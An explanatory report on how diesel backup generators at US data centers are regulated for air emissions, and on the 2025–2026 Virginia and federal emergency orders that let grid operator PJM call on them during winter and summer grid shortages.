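# Data center backup generators in the July 2026 US heat wave: emissions, air permits and air quality

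## Backup generators, their exhaust and the permits that limit them

US data centers keep backup generators, most of them diesel, to keep their computers on when grid power fails. Air permits limit how much those generators may run in a year. On 30 June 2026, during a summer of repeated heat waves, the US Department of Energy authorized PJM Interconnection (PJM), the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., to make data centers and other large customers run on their own generators as a last resort before blackouts. PJM came close to that point on the evening of 2 July but never used the authority. Under a companion order, power plants with a combined capacity of about 3.25 gigawatts (GW) ran beyond their permit limits. PJM also called on some customer-owned generators through its ordinary demand response programs.

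### PJM and grid emergencies

PJM runs the transmission grid and the wholesale power market across a territory that stretches from New Jersey to parts of Illinois and from Michigan to North Carolina. The territory includes northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. PJM has to match generation to demand at every moment. This is harder in a heat wave, because air conditioners raise demand while many power plants lose some of their output.

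When supply runs short, North American grid operators declare an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA), which has three levels. At EEA 1, the operator has all available generation in use and is worried about its reserves. At EEA 2, it can no longer count on meeting demand and asks customers to use less. At EEA 3, it is cutting off customers or is about to. The Energy Department's summer orders place the use of data center generators just before EEA 3.

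Demand response programs pay customers to use less grid power when the grid operator asks. A factory might stop a production line. A data center might move computing work to another region, or it might start its generators and keep working as usual. Each megawatt shifted to a diesel generator relieves the grid as much as a megawatt switched off, but the generator's exhaust pollutes the air downwind. PJM has a separate class, emergency demand response, for customer generators whose permits let them run only once an EEA 2 is in force.

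Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary issue emergency orders requiring almost any temporary change in how companies generate or deliver electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. These orders can override environmental limits, subject to conditions that Congress added in 2015.

### Why data centers keep generators

Data centers usually aim for "five nines" reliability, which means being up 99.999 percent of the time, with a little over five minutes of downtime a year. e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers' Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace—and Problematic* describes how developers try to meet this target with a grid connection, sometimes their own gas-fired plant, and rows of backup generators.

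When utility power fails, batteries carry the load first, because an engine needs several seconds to start, far longer than a computer can go without power. A controller detects the loss of utility voltage and starts the engines. Once their output is steady, a transfer switch disconnects the building from the utility and connects it to the generators. When grid power has returned and held for a while, the switch moves the building back, and the engines idle to cool down before they stop. When a grid operator asks a data center to use its generators, utility power is still available, unlike in an outage, so staff can start the engines first and move the load across in stages.

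Data center backup generators are large and numerous. An Amazon site in Manassas, Virginia, has a permit for 93 Caterpillar generators of 2.5 megawatts (MW) each, or 232.5 MW in all, according to Compute Law Blog's unsigned guide, *Air permits for AI data center backup generators*. The law firm Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026) cites an estimate that Virginia has permitted more than 9,000 diesel generators for data centers.

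Diesel generators make up about 80 percent of the US backup fleet, according to a rough, third-hand estimate reported by Compute Law Blog. Diesel dominates mainly because a site can store it in a tank, while a gas generator depends on a pipeline that may fail in the same storm that takes down the power lines. Gas generators are much cleaner, and Generac, which sells them, says they emit 95 percent less nitrogen oxide than diesel ones. Nobody has settled how many hours of backup a data center needs. In Texas, where the grid operator can now disconnect large users at peak times, some business leaders are considering 50 to 100 hours.

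### What comes out of the exhaust

Burning diesel produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), carbon monoxide, fine particles and unburned hydrocarbons, along with smaller amounts of toxic compounds such as formaldehyde and benzene. NOx is a mixture of nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO2), and NO2 irritates the lungs. Particles smaller than 2.5 micrometers, called PM2.5, include diesel soot and travel deep into the lungs. Carbon monoxide reduces the blood's capacity to carry oxygen, but outdoors it disperses quickly and is usually the least concerning of these pollutants.

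Ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of summer smog, forms in the air and is not emitted in the exhaust. Sunlight splits NO2 into NO and an oxygen atom, which joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone. On its own, the NO would react with the ozone to form NO2 again, and little ozone would build up. But hydrocarbon vapors (from fuel, solvents, trees and the exhaust itself) break down in sunlight into products that turn NO back into NO2 without using any ozone. As the cycle repeats, ozone accumulates over several hours, often well downwind of the engine.

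Ozone formation depends heavily on the weather. Strong sun drives the first step, heat speeds up the others and draws more vapor from vegetation and fuel tanks, and still air keeps the ingredients from dispersing. The afternoons when a grid operator is most likely to run short of power are often those when a kilogram of NOx makes the most ozone.

The effect on ozone depends on the time of day. After sunset, ozone stops forming, and fresh NO from exhaust destroys some of the ozone nearby. Generators that ran only from dusk to midnight would therefore add little ozone that night, though any NOx that lingered until morning could help form ozone the next day. Soot and NO2 can harm neighbors at any hour, and calm night air can hold them close to the ground.

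### Tier 2 and Tier 4 engines

Federal rules sort diesel engines into emission classes called tiers, with limits in grams of pollutant per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh) of work from the engine. For a generator engine above 560 kilowatts, which covers the usual data center unit, the two classes that matter are these:

| Pollutant | Tier 2 limit (g/kWh) | Tier 4 limit (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| NOx | 6.4, combined with hydrocarbons | 0.67 |
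| Hydrocarbons | included in the 6.4 | 0.19 |
| Particulate matter | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The Tier 2 column comes from *Summary of Previous Emission Standards* (2021) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The Tier 4 column comes from *What exhaust emission standards must my engines meet* (2007) in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Tier 4 generator limits are easy to miss in the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) summary table *Nonroad Compression-Ignition Engines* (2016) because they are in the footnotes. The main rows show 3.5 g/kWh of NOx for engines of this size, but that limit applies to other machinery.

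For large generators, the Tier 4 limits are 87 percent lower than the Tier 2 limits for NOx and hydrocarbons combined, and 85 percent lower for particles. These cuts are slightly smaller than the 90 percent or more that people often cite. The carbon monoxide limit is the same under both tiers. A 2.5 MW unit running for an hour at full load, and emitting exactly at the limit, would put out about 16 kilograms of NOx and hydrocarbons under Tier 2 and about 2 kilograms under Tier 4. It would emit 500 grams of particles under Tier 2 and 75 grams under Tier 4.

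Manufacturers cannot bring an engine up to Tier 4 just by tuning it. According to a technical paper hosted by DatacenterDynamics, NOx forms where the cylinder is hottest, while soot forms from half-burned fuel in the cooler parts, so an adjustment that lowers one tends to raise the other. Tier 4 engines therefore clean the exhaust after it leaves the cylinder, typically with a filter for the soot and a catalyst that breaks down NOx. This equipment costs money and takes up space, and the catalyst has to warm up before it works properly.

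Most data center generators are Tier 2 because the law allows dirtier engines for emergency use. The eCFR's *Standards of Performance for Stationary Compression Ignition Internal Combustion Engines* (2006) require a new non-emergency diesel generator of this size to meet the Tier 4 limits, but an emergency one only has to meet Tier 2. In return, owners must limit how long they run the emergency generator.

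### How long an emergency engine may run

To count as an emergency engine under those standards, a unit must supply power "during an emergency situation" and run outside emergencies only within set limits. The standards give examples of emergency use, such as supplying critical equipment when power from the local utility is interrupted or pumping water in a fire or flood, but don't define an emergency in general terms. States may set stricter rules than EPA, and their tests differ. Virginia's refers to a sudden and reasonably unforeseeable loss of power, wording that some guides wrongly attribute to the federal standards. North Carolina requires only that the loss of primary power be beyond the owner's control.

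The hour limits, in the eCFR's *What are my compliance requirements if I am an owner or operator*, were as follows in June 2026:

- In an emergency situation there is no time limit.
- For maintenance checks and readiness testing, the owner may run the engine for up to 100 hours per calendar year.
- In other non-emergency situations the owner may run it for up to 50 hours, and these count against the 100.

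The owner may not use the 50 hours for ordinary demand response, to reduce the site's own peak demand or to earn money from the grid. There is one exception, with five conditions. The local balancing authority (the body that keeps supply and demand equal in an area) or the local grid operator must dispatch the engine. The purpose must be to relieve local transmission or distribution constraints that could otherwise interrupt supply through voltage collapse or overloaded lines. The dispatch must follow a recognized reliability protocol, the power must serve only the site itself or the local network, and the owner must record who ordered the dispatch and under which standard.

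If an owner breaks these limits, the engine loses its emergency classification and must meet all the requirements for non-emergency engines. A Tier 2 diesel could then need major new exhaust controls or, as Williams Mullen warns, replacement. Similar rules cover gas-fired engines and hazardous air pollutants.

The allowance for grid support used to be wider. In January 2013, EPA allowed engines to use the 100 hours for emergency demand response once a grid operator had declared an EEA 2, and for periods when voltage or frequency deviated by 5 percent or more. Delaware and others sued. In its amended opinion in *Delaware Department of Natural Resources and Environmental Control v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), the D.C. Circuit found that EPA had acted arbitrarily and capriciously and reversed the rules containing the 100-hour exemption. The court gave engine owners until May 2016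 to adjust. EPA did not remove the invalidated paragraphs from the regulation until August 2022, according to its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Reciprocating Internal Combustion Engines* (2022). Since the ruling, an EEA 2 declaration alone has not been enough to let an emergency engine run for demand response under the federal engine rules. The owner needs a call that satisfies the five conditions, or an engine that meets the non-emergency standards.

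EPA's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid*, issued on 1 May 2025, restates the five conditions for using what remains of the allowance. It gives as an example a program at Duke Energy, a utility that had asked for a ruling. The program, PowerShare Mandatory 50, lets Duke call on customers' generators to head off local power emergencies and avoid rotating blackouts. According to Compute Law Blog, EPA accepted that an EEA 1 could justify a call if an EEA 2 was imminent. That trigger is earlier than the one in the 2013 rule, but generators may run for only half as many hours and only when there is a local grid problem.

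The guidance did not change the text of the regulation, and *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025), a note by the law firm Sidley, calls it nonbinding. The guidance also leaves unclear whether a regional generation shortage qualifies. The conditions refer to local transmission and distribution limits, but a heat wave can leave a whole region short of generation with every power line intact. EPA has previously distinguished between running engines to prevent grid instability and running them merely to add capacity, and running them in a regional shortage does some of both.

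EPA avoided that question for the 2026 emergency orders by stating that it considers operation under them to be operation in an emergency situation. Its statement is on the web page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, last updated on 1 October 2026. Hours run under the orders are therefore unlimited, and none count toward the 50. This is the agency's interpretation, and the text of the rule has not changed. The examples in the rule's definition do not obviously cover a data center that PJM orders off a working grid, because it has not lost its utility supply in the usual sense.

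### How a cap keeps a site out of major permitting

The engine standards apply to each generator. A data center also needs an air permit for the whole site, usually from a state or local agency. The type of permit depends on the site's "potential to emit", which is how much its equipment could release in a year, regardless of how much it actually releases. For emergency generators, EPA assumes by default that each one runs 500 hours a year.

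A site is a major source if its potential emissions exceed certain thresholds. In an area that meets air quality standards, a data center needs a major construction permit at 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, and generally needs a federal operating permit at 100 tons. In areas with a serious ozone problem, the NOx threshold is 50 tons. Major sources face a longer review before construction, and in areas that meet the standards they must install the best available control technology.

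The Manassas site shows how quickly a row of generators gets there. If all 93 units ran at full load and at the Tier 2 limit, they would emit about 1.5 metric tons of NOx and hydrocarbons an hour. Over 500 hours that comes to roughly 820 US tons, more than three times the 250-ton threshold, which the site would cross after about 150 hours. (No real site would run this way, since some of the units are spares and the rest seldom carry a full load. But potential to emit is a worst-case calculation.)

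Most large data centers avoid major-source permitting by accepting an enforceable cap, which makes them "synthetic minor" sources. The cap may limit tons of pollutant, hours of operation or gallons of fuel, and permits often combine these limits. The permit must also require monitoring and records so that an inspector can check compliance. One Georgia permit, for a QTS data center in Fayetteville with 205 diesel emergency generators, caps fuel at 670,000 gallons a year. At around 15 kilowatt-hours per gallon, a typical yield for a large diesel generator, that is enough for about 10 gigawatt-hours. If each unit were 2.5 MW, the fleet could run at full load for about 20 hours a year.

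Hour caps are simpler than fuel caps but less precise, because an hour at low load counts as much as an hour at full power. Fuel use tracks the engines' output more closely. Some permits add seasonal limits because of ozone. In Georgia, for instance, sites may run routine tests from May to September only between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m.

These caps can restrict a site even when the federal engine rule does not. Williams Mullen gives the example of a site with 50 generators and a combined limit of 3,000 hours a year, or 60 hours each. One outage of two and a half days would use up the year's allowance, even though the federal rule sets no time limit on emergency use. EPA's interpretation of the 2026 orders does not change the cap, because it concerns only the federal engine standards. Relief from the permit limit would have to come from the state agency or the Section 202(c) order.

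## September 2025 to May 2026: backup generators become an emergency grid resource

### Virginia's memo on planned outages

The owner of a Tier 2 emergency generator in Virginia could run it only for testing or after a sudden and reasonably unforeseeable loss of power. The state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) used to exclude any outage that a utility had scheduled, because the customer would know about it in advance. On 30 September 2025 Mike Dowd, who directs DEQ's air division, changed that interpretation in a memo. A planned outage can now count as an emergency if it is outside the owner's control and the owner had no more than 14 days' notice (National Law Review, *What Data Center Developers Need to Know*, 2025). DEQ considers all the circumstances in each case.

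The change came about because Virginia needs more than 100 transmission upgrades to deliver more power to data centers, and crews often have to take an existing line out of service before they can add a new one. DEQ told a reporter that "interested parties" had requested the guidance, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, supported the guidance.

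The memo still concerned sites that had lost their supply. Virginia DEQ had tried something broader in 2023. *An Order Granting a Temporary Local Variance* set out terms for data centers in Loudoun County, the center of the northern Virginia cluster, to run emergency generators whenever PJM had issued a "Maximum Generation Emergency/Load Management Alert". PJM issues that alert together with an EEA 1, so the generators could have run while the grid was still supplying the site. The variance is the closest forerunner of the 2026 federal orders, but it would only have permitted data centers to run their generators, while the federal orders could compel them to.

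A substation fire had already forced data centers in Loudoun onto diesel generators in the summer of 2025. Mike Turner, a county supervisor, said the generators ran for four or five days. Shoppers in a Walmart parking lot reported smelling fumes. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a local conservation group, compared the noise to planes landing constantly. Turner called the generators "filthy", but was not surprised by DEQ's memo because the county's grid was so constrained.

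Tyler Demetriou, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, objected that any increase in running time would add to local air pollution. He also criticized DEQ for trying to "shoehorn" planned outages into a definition that they don't fit, and argued that the agency should amend the regulation through formal notice and comment if it wanted a wider definition. Chris Miller, president of the Piedmont Environmental Council, said in the group's *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Should Not Loosen Rules* (2025) that nobody had studied the combined effect of the thousands of generators that DEQ had permitted site by site, many of them near schools and homes.

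DEQ answered that each data center still had to comply with its permitted emission limits, but those limits are so far above normal use that this is not very reassuring. Damian Pitt, a professor at Virginia Commonwealth University, found that data center generators run for only 4 to 7 percent of the time their permits allow, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. At that rate, the generators could run 14 to 25 times as much and stay within their permits. Virginia's legislative research agency estimated that in a worst case they could release 9,000 tons of NOx, about half of what all sources in Northern Virginia typically emit in a year. It also found that most operators had reported no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all of them lasting one to five hours.

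Counts of the generators vary somewhat. Bolthouse put the state's total at about 9,000, of which about 8,000 were Tier 2 and 4,700 were in Loudoun, but her organization's press release describes all 9,000 as Tier 2. Ann Bennett of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter later gave a total of about 10,000, including about 2,000 non-emergency units. That leaves about 8,000 emergency units, which matches Bolthouse's figure.

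Trinity Consultants' *VDEQ Proposes Guidance Document Clarifying When Emergency Generators Are Allowed to Operate* (2025) describes the memo's reporting requirements. Within 24 hours of learning of a planned outage, the owner must send DEQ the utility's notice, a justification for using generators, and a plan listing the units and their expected running time. If the outage lasts more than a day, the owner must report hours and fuel daily. The owner must also file a final report within five business days of power being restored.

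DEQ received 411 comments on the proposal by 2 December 2025, according to Virginia DEQ's *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages* (2026). Environmental groups had asked for 30 more days, which they expected to push the review into the term of the incoming governor, Abigail Spanberger. The memo took effect on 3 January 2026, before she was sworn in. By then DEQ had also begun revising its exhaust-control standards for data center generators, and the revision continued through 2026.

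### Where the 35 gigawatts came from

While Virginia was taking comments, Energy Secretary Chris Wright was proposing a much larger role for backup generators. On 2 December 2025 he told the North American Gas Forum, an industry conference in Washington, that the country had 35 GW of them that nobody could turn on. *Wright floats backup generators as grid fix* (Dabbs, 2025) quotes his comment on the reason: "That's just nuts. Emissions rules or whatever … people, come on."

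Wright's argument is based on peak demand. A grid needs enough power plants for the busiest few hours of the year, and some of those plants run little the rest of the time. If large customers supplied their own power during those hours, the grid could serve more customers without new plants. Wright said that running the generators for "a few hours a year" would in effect expand the grid's capacity by 35 GW. At the same event he also said that generators could meet most of the data center construction of the next few years, according to Bloomberg News' *US Eyes Diesel Generators to Meet Growing AI Power Demand* (2025). In an interview he said that the administration was still studying "the right way to do it".

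The basis for the 35 GW figure is unclear. The Energy Department did not respond when Dabbs asked for the data behind it. Officials have also described the capacity differently. Wright mentioned data centers and retail stores such as Walmart, while Alex Fitzsimmons, the acting under secretary of energy, said in January that it was at data center and industrial sites.

The 35 GW figure is plausible as a count of nameplate capacity. If Virginia's roughly 9,000 permitted data center generators averaged 2.5 MW, the size of the units at Amazon's Manassas site, they alone would total about 22 GW, though owners may not have installed all of them and the true average could well be lower. But nameplate capacity overstates how much the generators could help the grid. A generator wired only to its own building can reduce grid demand by no more than that building uses, and data centers install spares.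 Such a site that draws 60 MW and has 100 MW of generators can free up only 60 MW. If the department added up nameplate capacities, the usable figure is smaller than 35 GW, perhaps much smaller.

Wright's claim that owners can't turn the generators on was also too strong. Generators that meet the non-emergency standards can run outside emergencies, within their permits. Emergency engines have a 50-hour allowance for certain local grid problems, which EPA had restated in May 2025. The rules do prevent owners from routinely using Tier 2 engines as power plants.

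### The January letter

On 22 January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Wright asked the country's grid operators in a letter to stay in contact with the Department of Energy and be ready to make backup generation at data centers and other large facilities available. The department's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026) repeated the estimate, now as "more than 35 GW", and described a draft order under Section 202(c). It covered standby generators and batteries at data centers and major industrial or commercial sites, whether or not the equipment could feed power into the grid. Grid operators could use them only after exhausting demand response, and as a last resort before an EEA 3.

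The announcement put the cost of blackouts at $44 billion a year but did not mention diesel exhaust. In it, Wright's only possible reference to environmental rules was a complaint about "bureaucratic red tape".

Section 202(c) orders had more commonly let coal plants exceed their emission limits during emergencies (Wittenberg, 2026, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*). Applying them to customers' own equipment was new. Unlike coal plants, which are built to sell power and already follow the grid operator's dispatch instructions, data centers bought their generators to protect themselves. An order could now require them to use up fuel and engine hours to protect other customers.

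### The Winter Storm Fern orders

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, was the first to apply, on 24 January, and got its order the same evening. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* lasted until the end of 27 January and let ERCOT direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run just before or during an EEA 3. The department amended the order a day after issuing it. According to ERCOT (2026), the amended version allowed it to call on the generators once it had deployed all its available market services except those that keep the grid's frequency steady.

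It is not entirely clear whether Texas used the order. The ERCOT (2026) review of the storm lists Energy Department orders among its preparations, obtained in advance and "used when necessary", but that doesn't establish that any generator ran under one. Data centers and cryptocurrency miners did reduce their power use during the storm (Energy Connects, *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm*).

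On 26 January, PJM applied for an emergency order in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bryson, 2026). It forecast demand of about 147,000 MW the next morning and more than 140,000 MW for several days, with a possible new winter record, while fuel supplies were under stress. Michael Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations, asked the Energy Department to identify which data centers had generators available and to let those generators run despite any federal or state environmental limits.

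The department issued the order at 6:58 that evening. Its main terms, in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, were these:

- PJM, working with the companies that own the transmission lines, could direct backup generators at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites to run as a last resort before an EEA 3, or during one. The order set no minimum size for a site.
- Once the emergency conditions ended, the generators had to stop, after a reasonable time to ramp down.
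- Generators serving critical needs were exempt, including those at hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants, military sites and gas pipelines.
- Owners still had to follow "ancillary" environmental requirements, such as monitoring and record-keeping, as far as the emergency allowed. They also still had to pay any emission fees and buy any offsets or allowances that they owed.
- PJM had to tell the department within one day which generators it had directed to run.

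The order's terms do not explicitly repeat Bryson's request about environmental limits. The order required the generators to run and left Section 202(c) to govern the conflict with their permits. PJM had already received a separate order letting power plants exceed their permit limits during the storm, so by the end of January it had both of the powers it would receive again in the summer.

Duke Energy, the main utility in the Carolinas, received its backup generator order on the same day as PJM. The order ran until 30 January, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Orders to Deploy Backup Generation* (2026). It is unclear whether Duke called on any generators under the order. Duke was better prepared than most to do so, since it already had the PowerShare program for using customers' generators in local emergencies.

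PJM did not use its order. During the storm its spokesman, Jeff Shields, said PJM had not asked any data center to switch to its generators and did not expect to. He described the authority as a last resort to spare residential customers an outage. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): PJM Interconnection (PJM) Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) records that the department extended the order on 29 January to 2 February. On 4 February the department granted a request for rehearing. In its own review, published on 6 February and quoted in Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026), PJM confirmed that it "did not need to implement the order". The weather was warmer than forecast, and closed schools and offices lowered demand, though 29 and 30 January still ranked among PJM's ten highest winter peaks.

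The review mentions one lasting result, a procedure for calling on the generators that PJM and the transmission owners had written by the time the order lapsed. PJM planned to refine it in case it was needed again. PJM had no such procedure when it received the authority, and on 28 January Shields was still describing efforts "to establish a process" with data centers and transmission owners.

### Notice and monitoring

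Environmental groups in Virginia reacted to the PJM order within days. Bennett called the prospect of diesel generators running "twenty-four seven as primary power or de facto primary" scary. The order allowed generators to run only around an EEA 3, which a grid operator would normally hope to leave within hours, but it set no limit on the number of hours. Some Virginia data centers have generators within feet of people's homes.

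Irina Calos, a spokeswoman for DEQ, said that data centers did not have to notify the agency when they ran their backup generators, even in a declared power emergency. DEQ therefore did not know how many had run during the storm, including those that started because of a downed line rather than the federal order.

As a result, Virginia required owners to notify DEQ before running generators because of scheduled utility line work and to report hours and fuel afterwards, but they did not have to notify DEQ at all when they ran the same generators in a regional grid emergency, along with perhaps hundreds of neighbors. An inspector could eventually reconstruct what had happened from the records owners keep for their permits, but people downwind could not find out on the day.

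John McAuliff, a newly elected state delegate from Loudoun County, introduced a bill to require notice to DEQ and air monitoring in the area. He said every generator in Ashburn, the densest part of the Loudoun cluster, could be on at once and "right now, there's no one telling you."

The one-day report in the federal order would not have filled this gap. PJM would have sent it to the Energy Department, and it only had to list generators. The department could ask for more about environmental effects, but the order did not require PJM to report operating hours, fuel or tons of pollutant, to inform state air regulators, or to publish anything.

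### The May 2026 order

PJM asked for the same power again on 17 May, this time because of heat. Forecasts put temperatures in Maryland and Virginia in the nineties from 18 to 20 May. PJM expected demand of about 135,000 MW on the Monday and Tuesday evenings, less than in January, but it also expected 40,400 MW of generation to be out of service on the Monday, equal to 30 percent of forecast demand. Plant owners do much of their maintenance in spring, before the summer peaks.

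In the May letter, Bryson (2026) told Wright that PJM projected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the Monday peak, about 4 percent of demand and too little to meet its day-ahead reserve requirement. PJM had already recalled what plants and power lines it could from maintenance and declared an EEA 1. Bryson was also worried about how much power transmission lines could carry into the area served by the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia utilities. That area contains the northern Virginia data centers, so switching them to generators would have relieved the grid where it was most constrained.

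The request was broader than January's. It covered local emergencies as well as ones affecting all of PJM, and relief from local environmental rules as well as state and federal ones. It no longer depended on the Energy Department to identify the data centers. Bryson also wanted the order to state expressly that utilities could disconnect data centers from the grid, so that the data centers would switch to their generators automatically.

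A utility can disconnect a data center by opening a switch, without waiting for the site's staff to act. But the site's equipment would detect a real outage instead of a staged transfer. If some of the engines failed to start, the site would have no grid supply to fall back on until the utility reconnected it.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), granted on 18 May and effective until the end of 20 May, let PJM call on transmission owners and local distribution companies to carry it out "as needed", but did not include the express permission to disconnect that Bryson had requested. The trigger, the exemptions and the one-day report were the same as in January. The order dropped one environmental term from January's order, the statement that owners must still pay emission fees and buy offsets or allowances, and gave no reason. The omission did not by itself cancel those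 obligations.

Nothing suggests that PJM called on any generators before the order expired, although PJM has publicly confirmed this only for January. The law firm Gibson Dunn was already advising clients on what the orders might mean for them. Its *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), published the day after the order expired, described a trend toward treating private backup power as a reliability resource that grid operators could compel into service. The firm expected developers to examine grid constraints more closely when choosing sites, and to negotiate over who bears the risk of being taken off the grid.

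By June 2026 PJM had shown that it could get this authority within about a day of asking, and it had a written procedure for using it. But it was not known to have ever called on the generators, so it could not be sure how many would start or how much they would reduce demand on the grid. Their emissions would have been even harder to determine. A call would have produced a list of generators for the Energy Department, but no public system tracked their running time, fuel use or emissions.

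## The July orders and what they waived

Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed two emergency orders for PJM on 30 June 2026. Both took effect at 11:59 that night and lasted three days. The power plant order let listed plants exceed their permit limits when PJM needed them. The backup generator order offered similar protection to data centers and other large customers, but only while they ran their generators at PJM's direction. PJM never gave that direction, so the order did not free any data center from its air permit.

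### The environmental clauses of Section 202(c)

Most of the relief comes from the statute and would apply even if an order did not mention it. Section 202(c) dates from 1935, but it had no provision for emergency orders that conflict with environmental law until December 2015, when Congress added four paragraphs on such conflicts. They appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824a*.

Paragraph 2 requires the Energy Department to limit any order that may conflict with a federal, state or local environmental rule. The order may require generation only during the hours needed to meet the emergency. As far as practicable, it must also be consistent with environmental law and minimize environmental harm.

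Under paragraph 3, an action that is necessary to comply with the order does not count as a violation of any environmental rule it breaks. Whoever takes the action cannot face civil or criminal liability under that rule, or a citizen suit (a lawsuit that some environmental laws let private people bring against polluters). The protection also covers steps that a party takes "to voluntarily comply".

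Under paragraph 4, an order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days at most. The department can renew the order, but it must first consult the federal agency with the relevant expertise, which for air pollution would be EPA. The renewed order must include any conditions that agency considers necessary, unless the department explains publicly why a condition would stop the order from working. Under paragraph 5, if a court later overturns an order, anything a party had already done to comply with it remains protected.

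The Congressional Research Service describes these amendments as "essentially" a waiver of environmental law during emergencies, with limits. A variance, such as the one Virginia offered in 2023, changes in advance what a site may do. Section 202(c) instead leaves the permit unchanged and removes the penalty only for acts that an order makes necessary.

### What PJM asked for

Bryson, the PJM executive who made the January and May requests, applied for the backup generator order on 27 June. He forecast peak demand of 159,563 MW on 1 July and about 162,860 MW on 2 July, which could have been an all-time record. Temperatures were expected to pass 100°F in the area served by the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia utilities. He asked that large customers be able to run their generators "notwithstanding any applicable environmental limitations under federal, state, or local law or regulation".

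This time he defined a large load as a site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at each point where it connects to the grid, so that customers would know whether a call might affect them. The size of a site's generators does not affect whether it qualifies. A campus that draws 40 MW through each of three connections would seem to fall below the threshold, though the definition is loosely worded and Bryson said PJM might revise it in future requests.

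The terms of the backup generator order, as the Department of Energy extended it on 3 July, let PJM direct any backup resource outside the exempt categories and do not include the 50 MW figure. The department's May order had limited the authorization to data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites, but the July extension mentions such sites only in its explanatory pages. The 50 MW threshold is therefore best read as a description of which sites PJM planned to call. It is less clear that PJM would have broken the order by calling a 30 MW site.

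Bryson also repeated his May request for express permission to disconnect large customers. The extension again omits that permission, and its "as needed" wording may or may not allow disconnecting an unwilling customer.

PJM had by then turned its winter procedure into formal rules, which a stakeholder committee approved on 24 June. PJM first issues a warning. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, PJM and the utilities then work out how much load backup generators could serve in each zone. If PJM follows the warning with an "action", large customers have 15 minutes to switch to backup generators. PJM would take that step only after exhausting its other generation and demand response, and before lowering the voltage or cutting off customers.

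Bryson then requested the power plant order on 29 June, asking Wright to let every generating unit in the region run at up to full output, regardless of air quality or other permit limits. He said some units had little running time left under their permits and would have to shut down without a waiver.

### The power plant order

Wright granted somewhat less than this. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-32* (2026) covered only the units on a list called Exhibit A, and PJM could dispatch them only as needed to keep the grid reliable. But PJM could add a unit simply by notifying the department in writing, and the order protected that unit even for hours it had run before the notice. The department could reject an addition, but the unit stayed covered until the department told PJM.

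According to the order, PJM expected that plants might exceed their limits on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, ammonia and other air pollutants, as well as limits on wastewater and fuel use. The order cites the department's duty under paragraph 2 to limit operating hours and environmental harm. Plants still had to follow environmental requirements "to the maximum extent practicable", including those on monitoring and record-keeping.

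PJM had to tell the department every day which units had used the allowance. It also promised to publish the list, with each plant's name and location. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the web page where the department posted each version of Exhibit A, shows that the exhibit started with one unit and that PJM had updated it five times by 4 July. PJM said that none of the owners on the list objected to being listed.

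"Waiver" is a fair description for the listed plants. The department knew which kinds of limits the plants might break, accepted that they would break some, and told PJM to run them anyway if it needed the power.

### The backup generator order

The backup generator order does not name any pollutant or limit that generators are expected to exceed. The 3 July extension, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), sets out the operative terms in ten short paragraphs that closely follow the May order.

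As in May, PJM may direct backup resources to run as a last resort before or during an EEA 3, and they must then run. The order covers standby diesels, batteries and other on-site generation. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) reported the same scope for the original order.

"Last resort" has a fairly definite meaning here. Under the reliability standard quoted in the order, a grid operator must have all available generation online and have called its demand response before it requests an EEA 3. Customer generators in demand response programs would therefore normally run before an EEA 3, when the backup generator order did not protect them and they had to comply with their ordinary permits.

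The order keeps the May exemption for generators that serve "a critical reliability or backup need", such as those at hospitals and 911 call centers. Read literally, that wording covers every backup generator, so the exemption's limits have to be inferred mostly from the examples. The order does not explain how to treat a data center that hosts a hospital's records or a 911 system, or who would decide.

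Two paragraphs deal with pollution. One limits running to the times and conditions that PJM sets, "to minimize adverse environmental impacts". The other keeps the duty to follow "ancillary" environmental requirements, such as record-keeping, "to the maximum extent feasible", so an owner who can log hours and fuel during a call would still have to do so.

The power plant order requires plants to comply with all applicable environmental rules as far as practicable. The backup generator order requires this only for "ancillary" ones, which suggests that the main limits, on hours and emissions, could be exceeded. It also says that owners must comply with federal, state and local law after the order expires, which would be odd to specify if nothing had changed in the meantime. So although the order does not explicitly grant Bryson's request about environmental limits, its wording implies that a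 call could override them.

The one-day report to the department also carried over. PJM had promised to publish its list of power plants but made no such promise for the backup generators. Owners could seek to recover their costs, but their generators did not become capacity resources, which PJM pays in advance to be available. The order sets no penalty for a site that fails to start its engines.

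### Extensions and later orders

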